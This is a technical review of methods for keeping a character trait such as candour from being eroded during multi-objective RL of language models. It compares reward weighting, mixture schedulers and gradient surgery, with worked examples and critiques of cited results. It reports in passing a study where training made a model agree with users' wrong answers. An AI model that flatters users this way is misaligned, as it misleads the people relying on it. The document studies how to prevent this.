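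On a vision dataset of indoor scenes, GradNorm lowered the error on all three tasks compared with equal weights (depth from 0.944 to 0.925, segmentation from 70.1 to 67.8, surface angles from 0.192 to 0.174) and added about 5% to training time. In a synthetic example where one task's outputs were a hundred times larger than the other's, the model failed to learn the task with smaller outputs when the weights were equal, but learned it with GradNorm.

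The second step goes wrong with GRPO. A supervised loss falls as a model learns, but GRPO's loss starts near zero however well the model performs, because group-normalised advantages average zero by construction. Ramesh and colleagues point out that a task the model always fails can look the same as one it always gets right. The version Lu and Jiang tested uses this loss, so its estimates of progress with GRPO may mean little. A developer could instead measure how far the average reward falls short of its maximum.

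Even a corrected GradNorm has weaknesses in RL. It relies on measured gradient lengths, which include noise, and it raises the weight of a trait whose gradient is short only because most groups are uniform, even though better prompts would help more. Still, favouring short gradients is probably safer for a trait than favouring long ones, which did badly in Wu and colleagues' sampling test.

### Weights based on covariance

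The method that Lu and Jiang propose, Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA), uses their covariance law and needs no separate gradients. After each update, it computes the covariance between each objective's reward and the advantage of each response after clipping, within each prompt's group, and averages over the batch. It smooths this number over time to get $\bar c_m$ and compares it with a target $c^*_m$. The weight $\lambda_m$ then rises in proportion to the shortfall:

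$$\log\lambda_m\leftarrow\log\lambda_m+0.05\,\max(0,\;c^*_m-\bar c_m)$$

If candour has a target of 0.08 and a smoothed covariance of −0.05, its weight rises by 0.65% in one step. If the shortfall stayed the same, the weight would nearly double in 100 steps.

In the maths runs, the targets were 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for the other two objectives. CTWA gave the most balanced results on all three models. On Qwen3-1.7B, it had the highest accuracy and competitive scores on the other objectives, but on the two Qwen2.5 models it was less accurate than the Lagrangian method. CTWA adds negligible computation.

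A developer would have to adapt CTWA's targets for a character trait. The advantages have a standard deviation of about 1, so the covariance can't be much larger than the standard deviation of the trait reward. If 1% of replies earn a yes-or-no reward, its standard deviation is 0.10. A target of 0.15 is out of reach, and the weight keeps growing until the run ends. The same happens once 99% of replies earn the reward. Targeting a correlation or capping the weight would avoid this. The formula also never lowers a weight, so an objective can lose influence only when the others gain it. CTWA also doesn't help when the objectives use separate prompt sets, because the covariance can't detect interference between them.

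### Adjusting the mixture during training

Several methods from 2026 change the data proportions as the model learns. The simplest idea is to give more data to the task with the lowest reward. Ramesh and colleagues found that this put nearly all the weight on the current worst task until another became worse, and the number puzzles got almost none after the early steps. They therefore also measure recent improvement, so that a low-scoring task that is improving quickly doesn't get more data. A parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts relative to improvement.

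With nine tasks and a 3-billion-parameter model, a high $\lambda$ raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 points over ordinary GRPO and by 6 over DAPO, which filters out groups whose answers all get the same reward. It also lowered average accuracy somewhat. On a 7-billion-parameter model trained on maths, ARC and science questions, the gain over DAPO was 12.6 points. All these tasks have checkable answers, and Ramesh and colleagues leave other rewards as an open question. Judge scores will probably be harder to use, because a model that scores 0.6 on candour and 0.6 on maths accuracy isn't necessarily equally far along in both.

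*ASTOR* uses two different signals to divide each batch among its four coding tasks. The first is the variance of rewards within groups, which is high when the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The second is the average cosine between a task's gradient and those of the other tasks. *ASTOR* smooths both signals, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and adds them to get a utility $U_k$ for each task. Each task's share of the batch is proportional to $e^{U_k/\tau}$, so with $\tau=1$ the most favoured task can get at most 7.4 times as many prompts as the least favoured. *ASTOR* also picks prompts within each task by reward variance and recent progress, and sets a separate KL penalty for each task.

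| Average of ten scores | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture, ordinary GRPO | 34.3 | 41.2 |
| *ASTOR* with equal task shares | 36.1 | 42.2 |
| *ASTOR* | 38.7 | 44.3 |

The changing shares account for more than half of the gain, at least when the other parts are already in place. The temperature also matters, since the average on Qwen2.5-Coder fell to 38.1 at $\tau=0.5$ and to 36.9 at $\tau=2$.

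If applied to character training, *ASTOR*'s rule could remove a trait's data when that data is most needed. It would reduce the share of a rare trait, which has little reward variance, and of a trait that opposes user preference, which has a negative cosine. This didn't happen to unit-test writing, the coding task that conflicted most with the others. Its cosine sometimes fell below −0.4, but *ASTOR* still did better on it than the equal mixture. Even so, a developer who considers the trait a requirement should give it a minimum share that the scheduler can't reduce.

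An alternative that takes less compute is to measure first and then choose a fixed mixture. *Vero* (2026), on visual reasoning, runs one pass over 100,000 samples in equal proportions and records accuracy and reasoning length for each category. It then uses these measurements to build candidate mixtures, which it compares with equal proportions. The comparison is necessary because a mixture's effects can be irregular, as they were for chat in Cai and colleagues' runs on maths and chat.

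### A little trait data with a large weight

Developers often have a small, narrow dataset for a trait. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested whether such data can protect a model's existing good behaviour while the model learns something else. They used supervised fine-tuning, so the results apply to RL only by analogy.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained to give harmful medical advice, as an example of behaviour that should stay within one domain. Such training normally makes a model misaligned in general. Mixing in about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't prevent this, and made general alignment slightly worse. Giving those examples a higher weight reduced the misalignment, but the model then learned the medical task less well.

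The other experiment tested behaviour closer to candour. Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it on greatest-common-divisor problems in which some users proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. Every proposed answer was correct, so the assistant always agreed. The model got better at maths, but it also began to confirm wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly when asked directly, including questions about capital cities and medicine. As a remedy, the researchers added examples of the assistant correcting users about capital cities, but these did not protect the model on divisor problems. Only corrections on divisor problems protected it there. Results varied a lot between the six random seeds.

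In the medical experiment, a KL penalty on the alignment examples gave a better trade-off than a higher weight, and it looked promising in the sycophancy experiment. The penalty keeps the model's answers to those examples close to its original answers so, like any KL penalty, it suits only traits that the model already has.

Azarbal and colleagues conclude that the models overfit the small alignment set. Raising the weight on that set can't fix this, because it makes the same few examples count for more. A developer with 300 candour prompts about business plans would probably do better to write 300 more about essays, code and medical questions than to double the weight.

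### Putting the trait into general prompts

The developer can build the trait into the general prompts instead of using a separate set. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) did this with assigned personas in *PerMix-RLVR*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. Their variant added a randomly chosen persona to the system prompt for each problem and kept the problems, reward and training settings the same, so the reward did not measure how well the model played the persona.

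They then gave the models 16 new personas, including a maths expert, a carpenter and a "dumb" character. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a harder maths test, for the worst and best of these personas. Consistency is a role-play score that measures whether the model keeps its assigned identity.

| Training | GSM8K, average | MATH500, worst persona | MATH500, best persona | Role-play consistency |
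|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 28.6 | 46.0 | 3.19 |
| RL on plain problems | 86.1 | 34.0 | 49.6 | 3.06 |
| RL on problems with personas | 86.4 | 41.0 | 48.6 | 3.41 |
| Supervised, original solutions | 75.8 | 30.3 | 37.2 | 2.53 |
| Supervised, solutions rewritten in persona | 78.7 | 24.8 | 41.2 | 3.31 |

Ordinary maths RL lowered consistency from 3.19 to 3.06, but adding personas to the same problems raised it to 3.41 without lowering average accuracy. Training the model to imitate solutions written in persona also raised consistency, but made the model worse at maths.

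The accuracy results are more solid than the role-play ones. All the published role-play scores are multiples of 1/32, as they would be if two judges each gave 16 personas one whole-number rating. In that case, the fall from 3.19 to 3.06 is a drop in total points from 102 to 98, and the rise to 3.41 brings the total to 109. Oh and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, and a change of four points could easily be chance.

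Results on the other four role-play measures were mixed. Plain RL lowered the score for speaking like the persona from 2.44 to 2.13, a larger fall than in consistency, but raised the score for avoiding toxic replies from 2.91 to 3.25. The average of all five measures rose slightly, from 2.76 to 2.79. Adding personas raised the average to 2.87 and brought the speech score back to 2.44, though the model became a little worse at justifying its actions in character.

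#### The style-filter argument

Oh and colleagues explain the loss with a simple model of how a correctness reward affects style. Suppose each answer has a style $s$, and the original model solves problem $x$ with probability $\mu(s,x)$ when it writes in that style. The reward checks only the final answer. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy then uses each style with probability

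$$\pi^*(s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,\big[1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu(s,x)\big]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is how often the original model used it. The reward never looks at style, but it favours styles that tend to lead to correct answers.

Suppose a model writes 30% of its solutions in a chatty style that succeeds 40% of the time, and the rest in a dry style that succeeds 80% of the time. With $\beta=0.42$, the bracket is about 5 for the chatty style and 9 for the dry one, so the chatty share falls from 30% to 19%. Weakening the penalty lowers that share only slightly more, to about 18% as the penalty approaches zero. A style disappears only if it almost never gives correct answers. If both styles were equally good at maths, their shares would not change.

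By this argument, maths training should do little harm to traits that don't affect correctness, and should erode those that reduce it. It might erode warmth if friendly remarks use up a limited number of tokens. It might even strengthen candour on problems where noticing a flaw leads to the right answer.

The argument assumes that style and reasoning are separable and that a persona affects only style, which Oh and colleagues call a simplification. It also doesn't explain the most interesting result, that consistency rose above its original level when personas were in the prompt, because the same filter should still favour whichever styles solve more problems. The model may have learned to solve problems without dropping the persona, or the rise may be partly noise.

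#### What this suggests for a lasting trait

As with CRPO, a developer can't copy the method directly, because a lasting trait has to appear without a persona in the prompt. Jagadeesh and colleagues' control run also suggests that giving a model occasions to show a trait has little effect unless the trait is rewarded, so the general prompts need both the occasions and the reward.

For candour, some maths prompts could include a user's wrong working and a request to finish it, and some coding prompts could ask for a design that won't scale. The developer scores each reply for both candour and correctness. This trains candour in the situations where general training might erode it, which is where Azarbal and colleagues' results suggest it needs protection. The model is also less likely to learn candour only for prompts that look like candour training, and the developer gains a large supply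 of new prompts. However, the candour judge has to score more replies, and each of those replies has several rewards that can outweigh each other. A separate set of candour prompts is still useful for cases that general prompts rarely contain, such as someone asking for praise of their poetry. No published experiment has compared mixing a lasting trait into general prompts with training it on a separate set.

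### Choosing and adjusting a weight

Measurements on the original model can provide a reasonable starting weight. The calculation depends on the form of mixed RL, and nobody has tested it on a character trait, so it only helps narrow the search.

When several rewards score the same response, a developer can set the trait weight by first sampling eight replies to each of a few hundred trait prompts and scoring every reply on all the rewards. Within each prompt, the developer computes the variance $V$ of the trait reward and its covariance $C$ with the weighted sum of the general rewards, then averages each over prompts. If $C$ is negative, the trait improves only if its weight exceeds $-C/V$, and twice that minimum is a sensible starting weight. In the food-van group the minimum is 0.3, so the developer would start at 0.6. By the covariance law, candour would then improve at 60% of its trait-only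 speed. If $C$ isn't negative, weights that give the trait and general parts equal standard deviations are a good enough start.

With **separate prompt sets**, the number of trait prompts that the trait-only run needed is a starting point for setting their share of the mixed run. If candour levelled off after 3,000 prompts and the mixed run will use 51,200, a 6% share would be just enough without interference, and 10% leaves some margin. The gradients can then help show whether that share is large enough. If the general gradient is twice as long as the candour gradient and their noise-corrected cosine is −0.1, the first-order rule requires candour to have more than a sixth of the batch at equal weights, or a weight above 1.8 at a 10% share. A larger share is better than a larger weight while there are enough different prompts, because it adds less noise. These thresholds are approximate because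 Adam can change the balance.

Next, the developer can run short pilots at half, one and two times the starting weight and compare their held-out test results with those of the trait-only and general-only runs. A weight that works early can fail later, so the developer has to keep checking it during the full run.

| Reading during training | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| Negative covariance between the trait and the total score | Raise the trait weight, or gate the general reward on the trait |
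| Many uniform groups with no trait | Leave the weight alone and prompt for the trait while sampling, or find easier prompts |
| Many uniform groups that all show the trait | Reduce the share to a small minimum and use harder prompts |
| Short trait gradient, cosine near zero, varied groups | Raise the share, or the weight if prompts are scarce |
| Clearly negative cosine with one general objective | Reduce or redesign that reward first |
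| Trait improves on training prompts but not on new kinds | Write more varied prompts, or add the trait to general ones |
| General scores below the general-only run | Lower the trait weight |

It's best to change one setting at a time, by a factor of no more than about 1.5, and wait for the smoothed readings to settle. Adding a general reward also counts as a change because it dilutes the existing rewards, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o. A developer should also set a maximum weight in advance. If the trait weight has quadrupled but the held-out trait score hasn't moved and general scores are falling, raising the weight further will probably just make the model less useful.

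## Altering conflicting gradients before the update

Gradient surgery computes the gradients for candour and user preference separately and changes the update only when they conflict. In that case, it removes the part of one gradient that would lower the other's reward before passing the result to the optimizer. Raising the candour weight, by contrast, favours candour at every step, even on batches where candour and user preference agree.

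### PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad

Yu and colleagues introduced the best-known method, PCGrad (for "projecting conflicting gradients"), in 2020. If the inner product of the two gradients is zero or positive, PCGrad simply adds them. If it is negative, PCGrad first subtracts from each gradient its component along the other:

$$\tilde g_{\text{trait}}=g_{\text{trait}}-\frac{\langle g_{\text{trait}},g_{\text{gen}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{gen}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{gen}},\qquad \tilde g_{\text{gen}}=g_{\text{gen}}-\frac{\langle g_{\text{trait}},g_{\text{gen}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{trait}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{trait}}$$

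The update is the sum of the two altered gradients. Each altered gradient is perpendicular to the other objective's original gradient, so to first order it does not change that objective.

Suppose again that the trait gradient has length 1, the general gradient has length 4, and the cosine between them is $\cos\varphi=-0.3$. Their inner product is −1.2, so the plain sum lowers the trait reward by 0.2. PCGrad adds 0.075 times the general gradient to the trait gradient, and 1.2 times the trait gradient to the general one. The update becomes $2.2\,g_{\text{trait}}+1.075\,g_{\text{gen}}$, and the trait reward now rises by 0.91. Each objective's gain is $1-\cos^2\varphi$ times what it would be alone, or 91% here, regardless of the gradients' lengths.

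| Update | Trait reward | General reward | Weight on the trait relative to the general objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −0.20 | +14.80 | 1.00 |
| PCGrad | +0.91 | +14.56 | 2.05 |
| Projection that protects the trait | +1.00 | +13.36 | 2.20 |
| Projection that protects the general objective | −0.29 | +16.00 | 0.93 |
| CAGrad with $c=0.4$ | +1.33 | +12.97 | 2.53 |
| MGDA | +0.75 | +0.75 | 7.82 |

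The values in the last column can be calculated because each of these updates is a weighted sum of the two original gradients. On this step, a developer could get PCGrad's direction by multiplying the candour weight by 2.05. PCGrad differs from a fixed weight only in that it recalculates this number at every step.

MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

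$$\min_{0\le\alpha\le1}\ \big\lVert \alpha\,g_{\text{trait}}+(1-\alpha)\,g_{\text{gen}}\big\rVert^2$$

In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.89, and both rewards rise by the same amount. The gains look small partly because the update is short. If it were scaled to the length of the plain sum, each objective would gain 3.3, but the general objective would still give up a large gain.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, designed CAGrad as a compromise. It starts from the average gradient $g_0$ and looks nearby for the update $d$ that does most for whichever objective gains least:

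$$\max_{d}\ \min_i\ \langle g_i,d\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert d-g_0\rVert\le c\,\lVert g_0\rVert$$

With $c=0$ this is ordinary gradient descent, and as $c$ grows very large the direction approaches MGDA's. In the example the trait gains least, so CAGrad spends its whole allowance moving towards the trait gradient. (The table doubles the result, to make it comparable with a sum.)

The methods also differ in where training can end. MGDA stops at any point where no small step improves both objectives, and PCGrad stops wherever the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Either method can leave the model at almost any trade-off, depending on where it started. Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad with $c<1$ converges to a stationary point of the average objective. This can help or harm a trait, depending on the reward weights. If they favour flattery overall, CAGrad may protect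 candour for a while, but it still optimises an objective that favours flattery.

Yu and colleagues also proved that a single PCGrad step improves the summed objective more than a plain step if the gradients conflict strongly enough given the difference in their lengths, the curvature is high and the step is large. For lengths 1 and 4, the cosine must be −0.47 or lower, so the guarantee doesn't cover the example at −0.3. A developer who values candour for its own sake may still have reason to use projection, because the plain sum makes the model less candid.

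### Giving the trait priority

PCGrad treats the two objectives equally. A developer can instead leave the trait gradient unchanged and project only the general one. The trait then gains exactly what it would if trained by itself, and in the example the general objective gains 13.36, about 10% less than under the plain sum. If the developer projects only the trait gradient, the trait falls by 0.29, more than it would with no projection.

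Giving a trait priority, like gating on it, makes sense when the trait is a minimum requirement, such as candour about serious flaws. If a user-preference reward opposes such candour, that is a fault in the reward, and removing the conflicting part of its gradient loses little of value. If warmth conflicts with correctness, most developers would give priority to correctness.

The harm to the general reward from protecting the trait grows quickly as the gradients conflict more. When the two gradients are equally long, the general reward falls once the cosine between them drops below about −0.62. If they are exactly opposed, the update is the trait gradient alone, and with lengths 1 and 4 the general reward falls by 4. PCGrad would make no update in that case.

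Giving the trait gradient priority also makes errors in the trait judge more damaging. Suppose the judge gives high scores to replies that invent flaws in sound plans. Users dislike such replies, so the preference reward would normally discourage them, but a projection that protects the trait removes the part of the preference gradient that opposes the trait gradient. The judge therefore needs testing on sound plans before its gradient gets priority.

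Fang and colleagues tested priority in maths, protecting correctness while also training the model to stay under 4,000 tokens. Averaged over three runs each, a plain sum of the gradients scored 66.0% and projection scored 66.2%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Projection helped more when combined with their other technique, which balances gradients that agree. Balancing alone scored 65.5%, and both together scored 66.7%. So in this experiment, priority mainly helped by preventing a loss that balancing would have caused.

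### Projecting within each module

Cai and colleagues found that conflicts between maths and chat gradients varied from module to module, so they designed modular gradient surgery, which applies PCGrad separately to each module, such as one layer's attention block or MLP block. Suppose the inner product of the two gradients is −1.2 in one module and +1.5 in another. The total is positive, so ordinary PCGrad changes nothing, while the modular version removes the conflict in the first module. If the second module's value were +0.5, the total would be negative, and ordinary PCGrad would alter both modules, including the one where the gradients agree.

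They applied it to the equal mixture of maths and chat prompts described earlier, and added instruction-following prompts in a further experiment. The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks covering the training domains, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Model and training data | Ordinary mixing | Whole-model projection | Modular projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths and chat | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
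| Qwen-2.5-7B, maths and chat | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with instruction following | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, with instruction following | 44.6 | 43.0 | 45.0 |

With two kinds of prompt, modular surgery scored 4.3 and 4.5 points higher than ordinary mixing. Most of this gain came from projection, since applying it module by module added only 0.1 and 0.7 points. The modular version made more difference when Llama was trained on three kinds of prompt.

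The Qwen result is less impressive on closer inspection. About two thirds of the 4.5 points come from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where ordinary mixing had done unusually badly and surgery raised the score from 26.2 to 59.3. Adding instruction-following prompts to ordinary mixing raised Qwen's average to 44.6, almost as high as surgery had, and its chat average from 38.0 to 49.3. Surgery then added only 0.4 points, since the new prompts had already removed most of the interference it was meant to reduce.

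The Llama gains are harder to dismiss because they are spread over chat, instruction following and general knowledge, and they grew when the third kind of prompt was added. Maths scores fell from 34.1 to 33.5 in the two-domain run. Cai and colleagues report no repeated training runs for either model, so differences of a point or less mean little.

Excluding the LayerNorm parameters, which rescale activations between blocks, from gradient surgery caused a steep fall in both maths and chat performance, although these parameters are a tiny part of the network. Restricting surgery to the 1% of modules with the largest gradients helped chat but nearly eliminated the gain in maths. Neither result suggests an easy way to save effort by applying it to only a few modules.

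### Balancing gradients that already agree

Projection does not help a trait whose only problem is a small gradient. Fang and colleagues address this case with ORPG, which computes a separate clipped GRPO objective for each reward and then combines the gradients. It projects the gradients when they conflict and makes their contributions more equal when they agree.

Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the gradients' directions and $n_1$ and $n_2$ their lengths. The plain sum is $s=n_1u_1+n_2u_2$. ORPG also forms a reference that uses the square roots of the lengths, and stretches it to the length of $s$:

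$$b=\lVert s\rVert\,\frac{\sqrt{n_1}\,u_1+\sqrt{n_2}\,u_2}{\lVert \sqrt{n_1}\,u_1+\sqrt{n_2}\,u_2\rVert}$$

The update points along $(1-\alpha)s+\alpha b$ and again has the length of $s$. The mixing fraction $\alpha$ is a quarter of the cosine between the gradients, so ORPG hardly changes the plain sum when the gradients are nearly at right angles. It leaves the sum unchanged when they point in the same direction or are equally long, because $b$ then equals $s$.

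The main experiment used the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards described earlier. Every row below the first two keeps a separate objective for each reward.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| Plain sum of gradients | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| Projection only (PCGrad) | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| CAGrad | 5.183 | 6.626 |
| Balancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
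| ORPG (balancing and projection) | 5.589 | 6.904 |

Balancing accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the plain sum. The gradients never conflicted in the PCGrad run, so the projection was never used. This means the experiment can't show whether PCGrad works, and the small difference between PCGrad and the plain sum is chance. Conflicts appeared only with balancing, late in training, when about 19% of ORPG's updates needed projection.

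The size of the gain from balancing is surprising, because the rule changes each update so little. For gradients of lengths 1 and 4 with a cosine of 0.6, it turns the update by about one degree. The shorter gradient's objective gains 3.46 instead of 3.40, and the longer one's gains 18.34 instead of 18.40. Such small changes can compound in RL, since each update affects what the model samples next. But raising the weight of the shorter gradient's objective by 13% would turn the update by the same amount, so the obvious comparison is a run with a slightly different fixed weight. Fang and colleagues kept both weights at 1 throughout. The reward models used in training also scored the tests, which may have inflated the gain.

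Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, had already combined gradients this way in language-model RL. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length or squared length before applying MGDA. They trained Mistral-7B with PPO on helpfulness and harmlessness. On safety prompts, ordinary MGDA scored 7.34 and 5.94 on the two rewards, and GAPO scored 7.48 and 7.92.

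When GAPO has two objectives and divides each gradient by its length, its MGDA step makes no difference. The shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length always gives them equal weight, so GAPO just adds two gradients of length 1. Its success is therefore stronger evidence for equalising gradient lengths, as GradNorm does, than for MGDA. Li and colleagues also compared a version of GAPO that accepts user-chosen weights with an ordinary weighted sum of rewards. This version did better when the weights were fairly even (0.4 and 0.6), but the weighted sum did slightly better when they were lopsided (0.2 and 0.8).

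Like any rule that favours short gradients, balancing can't distinguish a trait that the general objective is overwhelming from one that the model has almost finished learning.

### Conflicting preferences without RL

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, used CAGrad to train on preference pairs instead of with RL. Their method, RACO, uses a DPO loss for each objective. One task was to write summaries that are both good and short. In 60% of the 92,858 training pairs, the better summary was the longer one, so the two objectives had opposite preferred answers.

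When one objective had a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2, training on a weighted sum of the losses generally improved the first at the expense of the second. RACO improved both objectives on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison at five weights, and RACO gave the better trade-off across the range. In tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, a judge model usually rated RACO's answers above those of the other methods, though not in every setting.

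RACO modifies CAGrad because the original tended to over-correct in favour of the objective with the smaller weight. CAGrad's correction is itself a mixture of the gradients, and RACO caps each objective's share of that mixture at the objective's weight. If candour has a weight of 0.2 and preference 0.8, and the correction is 70% candour and 30% preference, the cap cuts candour to 20% and leaves preference at 30%. RACO then rescales the result to the correction's original length. When the correction consists entirely of candour, as in the example with lengths 1 and 4, this rescaling undoes the cap.

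Over-correction is a fault, and the cap is right, if an objective's small weight reflects how little the developer cares about it. But if candour has a small weight only because its prompts are scarce, the cap limits its protection for no good reason, and the developer should first choose a weight that reflects candour's importance.

### The case for a plain sum

Gradient surgery had done poorly in independent tests before anyone tried it on chat models. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared a plain sum of losses with PCGrad, MGDA and three other specialised methods. The tasks were recognising overlapping digits and 40 attributes of celebrity faces, analysing street scenes, and controlling simulated robots with RL. The paper also added standard single-task training techniques to the plain sum. For the supervised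 tasks, these were dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training), weight decay and early stopping. For RL, they were reward normalisation, a larger store of past experience and a penalty on large weights.

No special method consistently beat the plain sum. On the robot tasks, this contradicted earlier results, including the improvement of more than 30 percentage points that Yu and colleagues had reported in RL. Kurin and colleagues think the earlier plain-sum baseline was weak because it lacked reward normalisation. On the face dataset, they also tuned weight decay for the special methods, so the plain sum's win there was not due to being the only regularised method.

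They argue that the special methods act as regularisers, which reduce overfitting. MGDA and PCGrad can stop at points where the summed loss would still improve, which resembles early stopping. With more than two tasks, PCGrad also handles the conflicts in random order, which adds noise. Without other regularisation on the face dataset, the plain sum reached the same accuracy as the special methods but overfitted sooner.

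*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, from the same year, reports large experiments on language and vision tasks in which the special methods gave no improvement over traditional optimisation. According to Kurin and colleagues, tuning the weights of an ordinary sum was enough to match the special methods. This result fits the last column of the table above, where each method amounts to a choice of weights.

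These results don't settle the question for character training. The main difficulty in the supervised experiments was overfitting to a fixed set of images, whereas a chat model in RL generates its own training examples. A method that does no better on average over 40 tasks can still protect the one task a developer cares about. Kurin and colleagues acknowledge that the plain sum may do worse in settings they didn't test.

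The newer studies only partly answer the criticism. A convincing study would use several runs to compare gradient surgery with an ordinary mixture whose weights, KL penalty and learning rate had been tuned as much.

- Cai and colleagues tried three data ratios for ordinary mixing but took their other settings from earlier work and kept them fixed. Qwen's large improvement from a third kind of data suggests that their two-domain baseline was far from the best available. Another baseline, which normalises advantages within each task and needs no separate gradients, had already closed a third of the gap between ordinary mixing and surgery.
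- Fang and colleagues repeated their runs and tested five settings of their own method, all of which beat the plain sum on both rewards. They report no search over weights for the plain sum, nor over $c$ for CAGrad.
- Chen and colleagues come closest on weights, having compared RACO with a weighted sum at five of them. But they also chose a different $c$ for each family of models (from 0.4 to 0.8), a setting that the weighted sum doesn't have, and their training was not RL.

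To run the missing comparison between projection and a fixed weight, a developer can easily log the relative weight that projection gives the trait at each step of a run. A second run then uses the average of those weights as a fixed weight, without projection. If the second run does as well, recalculating the weight at every step added nothing, and the simpler method is good enough.

### Noise and Adam

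The guarantees of projection apply to the measured gradients, and a trait's measured gradient is often mostly noise. In the earlier noisy-measurement example, the true squared lengths were 1 and 16 but the measured ones were 49 and 25, with the inner product still −1.2. PCGrad would then give the trait a relative weight of 0.98 instead of 2.05, and the trait would fall by 0.23, slightly more than under the plain sum. Even the version that protects the trait would let it fall by 0.18. On batches where noise makes the inner product positive, neither version changes the gradients.

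The solution is to calculate the weights from smoothed, noise-corrected lengths and inner products, obtained by splitting the prompts into halves as described earlier. With accurate values, protecting the trait gives it a weight of 2.2 again. The weight then changes slowly during training, more like the adjustable weights in the previous section than like PCGrad's. Modular surgery needs these corrections in every module, where the estimates use fewer parameters and may be even noisier.

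Adam can undo the protection as well. Fang and colleagues project the gradients, clip the combined gradient, and then apply a version of Adam. They note that their guarantee covers only the direction before clipping. Suppose the general gradient is (0, 4) and the trait gradient is (0.95, −0.3), which gives the usual cosine of −0.3. Protecting the trait produces the update (2.10, 3.34), which should raise the trait reward by 1. If Adam divides the first parameter's update by 8 and the second's by 4, they contribute +0.25 and −0.25 to the trait reward, so it doesn't change.

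Dividing each term of the inner products by Adam's $\sqrt{v_j}$ before calculating the projection would restore the guarantee, apart from the effects of momentum. In this example, the trait would then need a weight of about 3.2. No similar change would let projection prevent damage through curvature, which can occur even when the gradients are at right angles and there is no conflict to remove.

### Computing costs

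Projecting the gradients takes little time. Cai and colleagues measured 163 seconds of projection in a training run of about 30 hours. Extra backward passes are needed only when several rewards score the same response, as in Fang and colleagues' maths run. In that run, updating the model took 474 of the 789 seconds in an average step, but they don't give the time for an ordinary update for comparison.

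Altering gradients takes longer as the number of objectives grows. On the face dataset with 40 tasks, Kurin and colleagues found PCGrad about 35 times slower than the plain sum. With 50 robot tasks, the plain sum took roughly 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA took more than a week. A developer can limit the extra time without hiding a conflict by using three gradients: one for candour, one for the reward suspected of opposing it, and one for everything else.

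Projection also requires more memory. Under Cai and colleagues' formula, training on two objectives means storing four gradients, two original and two projected. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, that takes 56 gigabytes, or 7 gigabytes on each of eight GPUs. Li and colleagues saved memory by using only the last layer's gradients, which is risky because conflict varies so much within a network. Since projection amounts to reweighting the gradients, a developer could instead calculate the weights every 20 steps or so and use them in ordinary updates in between.

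### When the model never shows the trait

None of these methods helps if the model never samples the desired trait. If every reply to the candour prompts flatters the user, the candour gradient is zero. Its inner product with the general gradient is then also zero, so a monitor detects no conflict even if the general objective has eliminated candour. PCGrad and ORPG leave the general gradient unchanged. MGDA, applied literally, stops training because the shortest weighted average of a zero gradient and any other gradient is zero.

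If only one group in a hundred contains a candid reply, the trait gradient is tiny and noisy. Projection then removes one nearly random direction out of billions from the general gradient, which is harmless but helps very little. Prompting for candour during sampling, as described earlier, therefore has to come before projection.

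## Training the trait before, after or apart from the general objectives

A developer can also avoid mixing the objectives by training the trait before general training, after it, or in a separate copy of the model that is later combined with a generally trained copy. Each update then uses only one reward, so a preference reward can't outweigh a candour reward in the same update. But successive stages still change the same parameters, so a later stage can undo what an earlier one taught, and the later stage's reward won't show this.

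### Training the trait first

Two results from 2026 seem to disagree about whether a trait survives later training. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) midtrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals, meaning they continued its original text-prediction training on these texts before it learned to be an assistant. They then trained copies on either general helpfulness or coding.

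The main test, ANIMA, measures whether a model's replies take animal welfare into account. In one question, a farmer who is considering a cull asks for help managing wild horses. A reply that covered only the logistics scored 0%, and one that also raised the ethical issues and humane alternatives scored 100%.

| Training after the compassion texts | ANIMA score, 30 English questions |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
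| Supervised, helpfulness | 35.7% |
| Supervised, coding | 65.2% |
| GRPO, helpfulness | 15.4% |
| GRPO, coding | 30.3% |

Helpfulness training damaged the earlier values more than coding training did under both methods. Seawell and colleagues conclude that coding preserves those values much better. This is true of supervised training, but with GRPO even coding halved the score.

Some of the loss may have little to do with compassion. After supervised helpfulness training, the model's score on ANIMA's control questions also fell from 56% to 22%, which suggests that its answers got worse in general. On a broader test of moral reasoning, both GRPO models scored about half as high as the supervised ones. The two GRPO runs also used different reward models, so the prompts may not explain the gap between them. Every model in the comparison was trained on the compassion texts, so it isn't clear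 how much those texts contributed to any score.

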